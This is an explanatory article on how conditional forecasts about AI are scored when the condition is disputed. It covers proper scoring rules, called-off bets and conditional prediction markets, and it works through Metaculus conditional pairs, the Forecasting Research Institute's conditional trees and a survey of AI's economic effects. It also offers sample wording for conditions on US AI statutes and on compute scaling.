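# Scoring conditional forecasts about AI when the condition is disputed

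## Conditional forecasts, called-off bets and scoring rules

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take this form because outcomes depend on choices that nobody has made yet, such as whether legislatures will regulate AI or whether companies will keep paying for larger models. Someone who writes "if no regulation passes, computing power will double" has not predicted that no regulation will pass. If regulation does pass, the usual practice is to cancel the forecast, so scoring does not show whether it was good. If a law passes but people disagree about whether it counts as regulation, it is unclear whether to cancel the forecast.

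In one example, the condition (B) is "no US federal statute placing binding duties on frontier AI developers is enacted by 31 December 2027", where frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. The outcome (A) is "the AI computing power sold in 2028 is at least twice that sold in 2027". B is a negative condition, so it fails if such a statute is enacted by that date. The question has two branches, "if B" and "if not B", and a forecaster may well give A a different probability on each. Only one branch can come about, and the organiser normally declares an annulment on the other, which means that the forecast gets no score and any stakes go back to the people who put them up. The resolution is the official ruling on what happened, and the resolver is the person, panel, vote or data source that determines it.

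### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is compatible with either result, so judging it needs a formula that turns the stated probability and the result into a number. Weather forecasters had argued over such formulas for half a century when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that forecasters adjusted their forecasts to suit the scoring system, which they found easier to study than the weather. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the category occurred, 0 if not), summed over the possible categories (rain, no rain) and averaged over all occasions. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

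Brier's own example had ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time 0.44. Knowing the overall rate of rain therefore improved the score much less than telling wet occasions from dry ones. For yes-or-no questions, many people now count only the "yes" category, which halves the scale so that it runs from 0 to 1. The figures below use that version.

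The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1952. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Higher scores are therefore better, unlike with the Brier score.

Both are proper scoring rules. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, define a rule as proper when no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper when every other report has a worse one. Let p be what the forecaster believes and r what the forecaster reports. For the Brier score:

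Expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)
The second term does not depend on r, and the first is smallest when r = p.

For the logarithmic score:

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, the expected logarithmic score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope as r changes is (p − r) / [r(1 − r)], which is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score is highest at r = p.

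Plenty of reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the result, without the square, the expected penalty would be p + r(1 − 2p). For any belief p above one half, this shrinks as the report r grows, so someone who believed 70% would do best to announce 100%. Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. Wang and Yu describe one that depends only on which side of a threshold the report falls. With the threshold at one half, a forecaster who believes 70% does equally well by reporting 70% or 99%.

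Suppose a forecaster thinks A has a 70% chance if B holds, but is tempted to say 90% to sound decisive.

| Report | Brier if A | Brier if not A | Expected Brier | Log if A | Log if not A | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

Exaggeration makes the expected score worse under both rules. But it gives the better score seven times in ten, so one resolved question provides little evidence about a forecaster. The two rules differ most at the extremes. A forecaster who is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 after reporting 99% and 1 after reporting 100%. The corresponding logarithmic scores are −4.6 and minus infinity.

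Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that, under a proper scoring rule, an honest report is best if the forecaster is indifferent to risk and values a dollar equally whichever way the event goes. A chip salesman whose bonus depends on A doesn't meet these conditions. The expected scores in the table also take B as given, and the possibility of annulment changes a forecaster's expected score.

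### The called-off bet

Long before anyone scored forecasts, gamblers made bets that were called off if a condition failed. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of the theory of subjective probability, built on this practice. In a 1926 essay, Ramsey used such a bet to define the degree to which someone believes one thing, supposing another. De Finetti reached the idea at about the same time. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces de Finetti's version to a typescript dated September 1928, in which someone who bets that a coin will show heads if thrown, and then does not throw it, cannot claim to have won. In lectures of 1932–33, de Finetti used the example of a bet on a football match that is void if the teams draw.

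In formal logic, "B implies A" counts as true whenever B is false, so the man who never threw his coin told the truth. De Finetti's conditional has a third value, void, for those cases. The following invented probabilities for the AI example show the difference.

| What happens | "B implies A" in logic | Bet on A, called off unless B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute, computing power doubles (A and B) | true | won | 0.42 |
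| No statute, it does not double | false | lost | 0.18 |
| Statute, it doubles | true | void | 0.20 |
| Statute, it does not double | true | void | 0.20 |

The logical statement has a probability of 0.82. The chance of winning the bet, given that it stands, is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. The two figures can differ greatly. If a statute were nearly certain, for example, "B implies A" would be nearly certain too, whatever anyone thought about chip sales.

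The 0.70 is also the bet's fair price. Let q be the price of a ticket that pays $1 if A and B both occur, pays nothing if B occurs without A, and refunds q if B fails. A fair price equals the expected return:

q = P(A and B) + q × P(not B)
q × P(B) = P(A and B)
q = P(A and B) / P(B)

This ratio is the textbook definition of the conditional probability P(A given B). De Finetti wanted to derive it from betting behaviour rather than assume it. His argument, which Baratgin sets out from the 1937 version, does not rely on averages. It requires only that a person's prices do not expose them to a guaranteed loss.

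Say a trader accepts the probabilities in the table as prices but pays 80 cents for the ticket. An opponent sells the trader the ticket, then spends 42 cents on a claim that pays $1 if A and B occur and 32 cents on a claim that pays 80 cents if B fails. Those two claims cover everything the opponent could owe and cost 74 cents in total, so the opponent keeps six cents whatever happens. If the trader priced the ticket at 60 cents, the opponent would buy it, sell the trader the matching claims, and again keep six cents. The opponent can lock in a profit at any ticket price other than 70 cents.

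### The same price from four securities

A conditional market is a prediction market that refunds trades unless the condition occurs. The economist Robin Hanson showed how to get the same result without refunds, using ordinary claims on combinations of events. Hanson (1996), in *Policy Markets*, imagined four assets, each worth $1 in one of four cases: Clinton wins the presidency and there is a war, Clinton wins and there is no war, and the same pair if Clinton loses. His later slides, *Conditional Markets*, apply the scheme to a military decision, splitting a dollar into four claims according to whether the United States moves troops and whether war follows. One of the four must pay, so the full set is always worth $1. Traders swap "$1 if war and troops move" for a fraction of "$1 if troops move", and the fraction they settle on is the market's probability of war given that troops move.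 A second pair of claims gives the probability of war if the troops stay put, and the decision-maker compares the two.

In the AI example, a trader with 70 cents first splits it into 70 cents payable if Congress passes no statute (B) and 70 cents payable if it does. The trader then swaps the first part for a claim to $1 if B holds and computing power doubles (A). If there is no statute, the trader collects $1 if computing power doubles and nothing if it doesn't. If there is a statute, the part the trader kept pays 70 cents, which refunds the stake as in a called-off bet. The invented prices also give A a probability of 0.20/0.40, or 0.50, if there is a statute. That is 20 points lower than without one, but the gap is not necessarily the effect of legislating, since whatever leads Congress to act may also affect chip sales.

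Markets of this kind have trouble finding traders. Hanson points out that N events yield roughly N² possible conditional questions, few of which will attract a buyer and a seller at the same moment. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) describes a market scoring rule, which lets people trade without waiting for a counterparty. There is always one current set of probabilities, and anyone may change it. Once the result is known, each trader receives the score of their new report minus the score of the one it replaced, so they can expect to profit if they improved the forecast and lose if they made it worse. Each small change amounts to a small bet at the current odds, so the probabilities act as prices, and buying a claim raises its price while selling lowers it. Because each report's score is subtracted from the next trader's payment, the sponsor owes only the difference between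 the scores of the last report and the first. If the sponsor uses the logarithmic rule with four claims that start at 25 cents each, and pays $100 per unit of score, it can lose at most $139.

The logarithmic version suits conditional questions particularly well. Suppose a trader wants to raise the probability of A given B from 0.70 to 0.80 without changing anything else. The first two probabilities in the table move from 0.42 and 0.18 to 0.48 and 0.12, and the two for the statute branch stay the same. On the same scale, the trader gains about $13 if A and B occur, loses about $41 if B occurs without A, and, by the same arithmetic, neither gains nor loses if B fails. Hanson proved in the 2007 paper that a logarithmic bet on A given B always leaves the probability of B unchanged, and that no other rule guarantees this once there are three or more possible results. Under Brier's rule, a bet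 with no gain or loss if B fails would generally shift the market's estimate of whether Congress will legislate, even though the trader has expressed no view on that. Many platforms today don't use automatic market makers, however. Polymarket, the world's largest by trading volume in Wang and Yu's survey, matches buyers' orders with sellers'.

### Three ways to contest a condition

All of this depends on everyone eventually knowing whether B occurred. Hanson (2003) explicitly assumes that someone can verify the variables afterwards "with little controversy". That assumption is safe enough for a coin toss or a football match, but often not for conditions about AI policy, where it can fail in three ways.

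One cause of disputes over the condition B is vague wording. A statute might require frontier developers to file a yearly report but set no penalty for failing to do so. Two careful readers can agree on every fact about that law and still disagree about whether it creates a binding duty, and so about whether B is true. Platforms also lack a shared standard for writing questions. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) found that prediction markets differ substantially in how they specify and resolve events, and that there is no machine-checkable way to establish that two contracts concern the same event.

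Precise wording does not rule out a dispute over whether the condition was met. Under the US Constitution, a bill that the president neither signs nor returns within ten days, excluding Sundays, becomes law unless Congress has prevented its return by adjourning. Presidents and Congresses have disagreed over which adjournments prevent a return. If a bill were left unsigned in December 2027, both sides could agree on what "enacted" means but disagree over whether the bill had been enacted. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that, in prediction markets generally, an incorrect resolution changes which traders receive the collateral.

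The forecast can also influence the condition. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when market prices suddenly indicate a likely military strike, the other side's planners may infer that the decision is near and speed up their defences or reconsider escalation. Similarly, if a market gave computing power a 95% chance of doubling without a statute, some members of Congress might take that as a reason to pass one.

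## How AI forecasters ask and score conditional questions now

### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

The modern method most like the called-off bet is the conditional pair, which the forecasting platform Metaculus introduced in February 2023. Metaculus involves no money. Its users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the platform combines these into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. To create a conditional pair, someone picks two existing yes-or-no questions on the site, a "parent" (the condition) and a "child" (the outcome). Users then forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves yes and once assuming it resolves no.

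Metaculus (2023) launched the format with a pair of questions about search engines. The parent question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child question was whether Alphabet, which owns Google, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Users gave the child a 56% chance if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. The argument for the format was that two people can give identical answers to both questions and still have very different ideas of how they connect. In the AI example, two forecasters might agree that B (no statute) has a 60% chance and A (computing power doubles) a 62% chance, but give different answers to the conditional questions. One expects a statute to slow growth, and gives A a 70% chance without a statute and 50% with one. The other thinks Congress has no bearing on chip sales, and gives A a 62% chance either way.

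According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the platform follows the usual practice and annuls the branch that does not occur. If Congress passed no statute, the first forecaster's 70% would be scored and the 50% would not. The 20-point gap between the two, which is probably what a reader of the forecast most wants to know, is never itself scored against an outcome.

Because the parent is an existing question, it already has written criteria, and the site's administrators rule on it. If they find the facts too unclear to rule on, neither branch has a settled condition. Metaculus later let the child be a number or a date, so users could forecast when people will reach Mars if SpaceX does or does not first reach orbit. In the AI example, this would remove the arbitrary line at "twice", because forecasters could give a range of growth rates for each branch. It would not help with a weak statute, because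 the parent still has to be yes or no.

Metaculus showcased the format in its *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024. It added one conditional pair a week, about 60 in all, and entrants forecast both branches of each. At most one branch of each pair can be scored, so a complete entry would contain about 120 forecasts and receive at most about 60 scores.

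Sixty scores are enough to detect gross exaggeration but not much else. Suppose the 60 outcomes are independent and each has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 70% will get a better total Brier score than one who always says 90% about 94 times in 100, but will beat one who always says 75% only about two times in three.

Metaculus announced the Cup's winners in February 2025 but appears to have published no analysis of how accurate the conditional forecasts were. It did examine all the AI-related forecasts on its platform and found that the combined predictions robustly outperformed naive baselines. That is some reason to take its AI forecasts seriously, but the result covers AI questions in general, and forecasts on conditional pairs could be more or less accurate.

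### Conditional trees

A conditional pair can join any two questions, even ones that are barely related. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for conditions whose answers would change people's minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. They then named earlier events that would shift this probability substantially and that they thought were at least 10% likely, in some cases given that another event had already happened. Chains of these events form the "tree".

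The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written criteria. One resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters gave a probability for each event and said how their view of extinction would change if the event did or did not happen.

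To rank the questions, the researchers used the "value of information", which depends on how far a forecaster expects to move on learning the answer. If B is the earlier event and A is extinction, an expected movement has this form:

Value of information = P(B) × d[P(A given B), P(A)] + P(not B) × d[P(A given not B), P(A)]

Here d is some measure of the distance between the new probability and the old one. It has to ignore direction, because a consistent forecaster's upward and downward movements, weighted by their chances, always cancel out. An event that would greatly change the forecast but is almost impossible gets a low value, since P(B) is very small.

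If d is the squared difference, the value of information is the improvement a forecaster expects in their Brier score for A from learning B. The AI example gives:

0.60 × (0.70 − 0.62)² + 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.62)² = 0.0096

Without knowing whether there will be a statute, the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356. Knowing would reduce the expected score to 0.2260. Knowing the answer to a question that completely determined the outcome would reduce it to 0, so learning about the statute provides about 4% of the largest possible reduction.

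McCaslin and colleagues also express their results as a percentage of the maximum. They compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative). The ratio was eleven for questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffectual response, scored 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms.

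The platform questions were a fairly weak baseline, since they were popular because people cared about the answers, and nobody had chosen them as signs of extinction. The comparison also relies on eight people, who made some of their forecasts very quickly and often had to estimate tiny probabilities. It measures only what those eight expect to learn, so someone with a mistaken theory of how AI might cause extinction could rate a useless indicator very highly.

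Small changes to a condition can also matter a great deal, and two kinds of AI "warning shot" have moved experts' forecasts of extinction in opposite directions. A reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems began shutting people out of elections or bank accounts, when such an event might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each of these events. It also said that in another study, a group with many of the same members thought extinction less likely if AI killed large numbers of people or did great damage, mostly because they expected society to respond.

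Scoring the extinction forecasts will take most of a century. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that invites the public to forecast four of the indicators and their conditional pairs with extinction, has an end date of 1 July 2100. An indicator that resolves in 2030 will settle which conditional forecast applies, but that forecast may not be scored for another 70 years. If the population did fall below 5,000, hardly anyone would be left to receive a score, so a forecaster who cares only about scores they might live to see does best to report 0%, whatever they believe. FRI proposes that, as the indicators begin to resolve in 2030, researchers check whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would. This would be a useful test of whether people can predict their own reasoning, but they could pass it and still be wrong about extinction.

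### Scenarios for 2030

Forecasts of economic growth are much easier to score than forecasts of extinction, because the US government publishes growth figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast growth, employment and inequality, first taking everything into account and then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

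In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robots can do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and a robot can walk into any home in the world, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing. A capability counts even if nobody has adopted it, as long as AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

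Respondents imagined a panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists that would resolve the question at the end of 2030, with each member choosing the scenario that best matched the world. They then forecast the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice. Economists on average gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These forecasts may soon be out of date. In a separate expert panel that answered the same question in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, against 10% in the main survey, although the two samples differ.

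The median forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) were as follows.

| Group | 2025–2029, all things considered | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

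Karger and colleagues also wanted to know whether people disagree about growth because they disagree about AI or because they disagree about economics. Respondents had given a low, middle and high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set. A person's overall forecast should be a blend of the rapid scenario and everything else, weighted by the chance they give to each. The researchers could therefore work backwards to what each person must believe about growth if progress is not rapid. Some answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible, and they dropped those. They then pooled the rest and divided up the total variance. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, the shares were:

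| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

The last two rows add up to about 5% of the variance, which is how much would be removed by learning for certain whether progress had been rapid. This is the squared version of the value of information. In the table, disagreement about economics accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about AI for 0.3%, contrary to the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the disagreement is about AI and not about economics. The AI figure is so small because economists as a group expect the rapid scenario to add only about one percentage point to growth.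 A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of 6.7% or less and a quarter gave it 20% or more, but that 13-point gap shifts the growth forecast by only 0.13 points.

This result depends on respondents having the same scenario in mind. If one economist pictures the rapid scenario with capable robots and another pictures it without them, the difference in their growth forecasts looks like a disagreement about economics when it is about AI. The researchers think this problem is minor because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This shared departure may keep the comparison with Cunningham valid, but scoring the forecasts is still a problem because those respondents were not forecasting under the condition as written.

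### Payment and coherence checks

The survey paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public a flat $30, later $40. It also awarded prizes for the best written rationales, including ten of $500 for the experts. The paper mentions no reward for accuracy, so no scoring rule gave respondents a financial reason to report what they believed. They also had no financial reason to distort their answers, except perhaps to make their rationales more impressive.

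In place of scores, the researchers checked whether each person's answers fitted together. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, the overall forecast must equal the average of the scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. An economist who held the average probabilities and gave the median growth forecasts would get:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

That is very close to the 2.5% that the median economist gave directly. But the formal check on this was very loose. It flagged a respondent only if the two numbers differed by more than five times the overall forecast, or over 12.5 percentage points for a forecast of 2.5% growth.

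A stricter check flagged any overall forecast outside the range of the three scenario forecasts. For example, someone who forecasts 2%, 2.6% and 3.3% for the scenarios cannot consistently forecast 4% overall. Other checks flagged forecasts that didn't rise or fall steadily from the slow scenario to the rapid one, effects in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of participants gave, and effects that changed direction between 2030 and 2050. Checks also flagged implausibly large or small numbers and shares of the labour force that added up to more than 100%.

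The researchers emailed people whose answers were flagged and invited them to reconsider, but told them they could keep any answer they believed. They excluded only respondents who failed the range check and made no correction. The main growth results retain 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The medians barely moved, with the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario falling from 3.5% to 3.3%. Checks like these catch typing errors and muddled thinking, but not a forecaster who is consistently wrong. A message pointing out that most people expect the opposite effect might also nudge an honest dissenter towards the majority.

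### When software and robots progress at different speeds

Suppose that at the end of 2030 AI outperforms every freelance programmer and writes prize-worthy novels, while household robots still need a familiar kitchen and occasional human help. The software matches the rapid scenario and the robots match the slow one. The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. The instructions are to choose the best overall match, but they don't specify how much weight to give each area, so two panellists who agree about everything AI can do could still vote differently.

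A vote would select a scenario, but a few panellists might decide the result. If 40 of 100 panellists chose rapid, 35 moderate and 25 slow, the rapid scenario would win even though 60 had chosen another scenario. If three of its voters switched to moderate, moderate would win. If growth had been 2.6%, the median economist's forecast would be exactly right for the moderate scenario and 0.7 percentage points too high for the rapid one. Those three votes would therefore determine which forecast was scored, even though nothing about AI or the economy had changed.

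The timing makes this worse, because the first growth forecast covers the period up to the beginning of 2030 and the panel is supposed to vote at the end of that year. Panellists could know the growth outcome before they rule on the condition. If growth had been disappointing, some might doubt that AI progress had been rapid, so the panel would be more likely to rule that progress was rapid when growth was high.

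The three designs differ in who settles the condition and in how long forecasters must wait.

| Design | Who rules on the condition | What gets a score | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus conditional pairs | Site administrators, using the parent question's criteria | The forecast on the branch that occurs | Once both parent and child have resolved |
| FRI's conditional trees | Site administrators, for the indicators posted on Metaculus | No extinction forecast yet; FRI proposes to check whether forecasters revise their views as they predicted | Indicators from 2030; extinction by 2100 |
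| Karger and colleagues' scenarios | An imagined expert panel, by its most common choice | No accuracy reward; official data would allow a comparison with the growth forecasts for the winning scenario | After the panel votes at the end of 2030; from 2050 for the later forecasts |

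## Deciding whether the condition was met

People can explain what they mean by "if no regulation passes" or "if scaling continues" when asked in conversation, but a resolver who has to rule on those conditions two years later needs written definitions. As of December 2026, both conditions are true on some ordinary readings and false on others.

### "If no regulation passes"

The United States already regulates frontier AI, but mostly through its states. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). The law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December. Illinois went further in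 2026 and made outside evaluations compulsory. Congress had not yet enacted a comprehensive framework when the law firm Morrison Foerster reviewed these state laws in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

Actions by the president are harder to classify. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Donald Trump issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Companies can decline, and according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026), the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. But on 12 June the government also issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for people who are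 not US citizens. The directive was binding and needed no new statute. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) described the framework that followed the order as licensing in all but name. The administration has not published that framework, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers.

Some question writers deliberately include such orders. One contest question, quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is whether the US will enact an "AI safety federal statute or executive order" in 2026. The resolver has to decide whether a voluntary order counts and whether this one is about safety.

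Pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law, causes a different problem, because a new statute could leave developers with fewer duties than before. A law that only stopped states from regulating AI would still be a law about AI. The drafts in Congress combine pre-emption with new duties. A House draft would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks while barring states from targeting model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Either draft would make B fail, because B depends on whether a federal statute creates duties, not on whether the total burden goes up.

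According to Morrison Foerster, California, New York and Illinois each let a state agency accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of some of the state's own requirements, if the federal version is at least about as strict. A developer who chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it has broken state law. A federal standard with no penalties of its own could therefore become enforceable through a state, and the original wording of B does not make clear whether such a standard counts as a binding duty under a federal statute.

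The answer also depends on which date counts.

| What counts as regulation | When "no regulation passes" failed |
|---|---|
| Any law on frontier AI, anywhere | June 2024, with the European Union's AI Act |
| Any US law, from the legislature's vote | June 2025, in New York |
| Any US law, from signature | September 2025, in California |
| Any US law, from the day it takes effect | By 1 January 2026, in California |
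| Any presidential order on frontier models | October 2023, with an order from President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| A federal statute with binding duties on frontier developers (B) | Not yet; drafts only |

Anyone who makes this forecast in December 2026 presumably means new regulation, so the condition needs a start date as well as a deadline. A version of B that a stranger could settle might read:

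> B holds unless a qualifying bill becomes US federal law after this question opens and by 31 December 2027. A bill qualifies if it (1) requires or forbids some conduct by companies because they develop AI models, (2) applies to at least one company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and (3) lets a federal agency or court penalise a company that does not comply, or stop it from releasing a model. A bill can qualify even if its duties start later. State and foreign laws, executive orders and agency directives do not count, nor does a statute that only overrides state law. A bill counts as law only if the National Archives has given it a public law number by 31 March 2028.

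Under this wording, B still holds if a statute requires a yearly report but sets no penalty. If the president and Congress disagree about whether an unsigned bill became law, the resolver checks whether it has a public law number. The drawback is that B now leaves out things that may affect chip sales more than a mild statute would. If the unpublished framework does work as a licensing system, it could reduce demand for chips while B still holds, so forecasters have to allow for that in the "no statute" branch.

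Using enactment rather than entry into force also has a drawback. A statute signed in December 2027 with duties starting in 2029 would make B fail, even though no developer would have to comply during the year in which chip sales are counted. Enactment is the right test only if companies change their chip orders before a law takes effect because they expect it.

### "If scaling continues"

Scaling means making AI more capable by using more computing power. All the usual measures of computing power are still rising, so the dispute would be about how fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Scaling has therefore continued if any growth counts, but not if growth must match the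 2023 rate.

Some measures of AI scaling have risen faster than the world's total computing capacity. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. According to the same list, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. It estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If someone defined "scaling continues" as "computing power at least triples each year", whether the condition was met would depend on whether they measured total capacity or the computing power used to train frontier models.

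| Measure | Growth per year | Does it at least triple? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | No |
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | No |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | Too close to call |
| Largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | Yes |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | Yes |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | Yes |
| Training of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | Yes |

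Naming one organisation's estimate is not enough either, because the estimate can change with the period it covers. A January 2026 summary of Epoch's work, *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), puts growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). The October figure starts in 2024, so it leaves out the surge of 2023. Both can be right for their own periods, but a condition that said only "Epoch's growth estimate is at least 3" would have been met in January but not in October. A single quarter would also be a poor test. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

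In the running example there is also a trap. The outcome A is that chip sales, measured in computing power, at least double in 2028. If "scaling continues" meant the same thing, A would have a 100% chance given the condition, and the forecast would be worthless. The condition has to use another quantity or an earlier period, for example:

> Scaling continues if the computing power of AI chips sold in 2027 is at least twice that of chips sold in 2026, using Epoch AI's central estimates for both years as they stand on 30 June 2028. If Epoch no longer publishes them, the question is annulled.

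Taking both years' figures from the same edition matters. If Epoch changed how it compares different chips and the resolver used an old figure for 2026 and a new one for 2027, the revision could look like growth.

### Choosing a resolver

Policy questions are harder to settle than most of what people bet on. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) rated contracts about Africa and Latin America from zero to four on how easily an outsider could settle them. Sports contracts averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98, while politics and governance averaged 2.52 and security and conflict 0.67. A condition about an AI statute probably belongs with politics and governance.

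A named data source leaves the least room for argument, but it can be late or wrong. *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, from a16z crypto, describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end that paid out according to the federal personnel office's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November and the website changed on the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. Someone may also tamper with the source. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the map showed a false Russian advance a few hours before the deadline, Polymarket paid out on "yes", and the institute later disowned the edit and fired a staff member.

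Platform staff can use common sense where a data source can't. At Kalshi, a large US prediction market, an employee rules on each contract. Administrators do so at Metaculus, whose competition rules leave the decision to its "sole discretion". Metaculus can also correct a ruling, but it generally won't award new prizes afterwards (Metaculus, 2025). For questions that could rank in the top 1% by impact, it names a "Resolution Council" of one or more people in the question's criteria. Naming the judge early is sensible. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the deadline at the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "restaurant" and "regularly" meant, and the bet needed an arbiter. If the parties had picked one in 2016, each could have asked what those words meant before betting.

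Where no data source exists, an expert panel can judge instead, as in the 2030 scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a longer-range example. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Nobody is likely to test a system against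 every such occupation, so a vote is probably the only practical way to settle the question.

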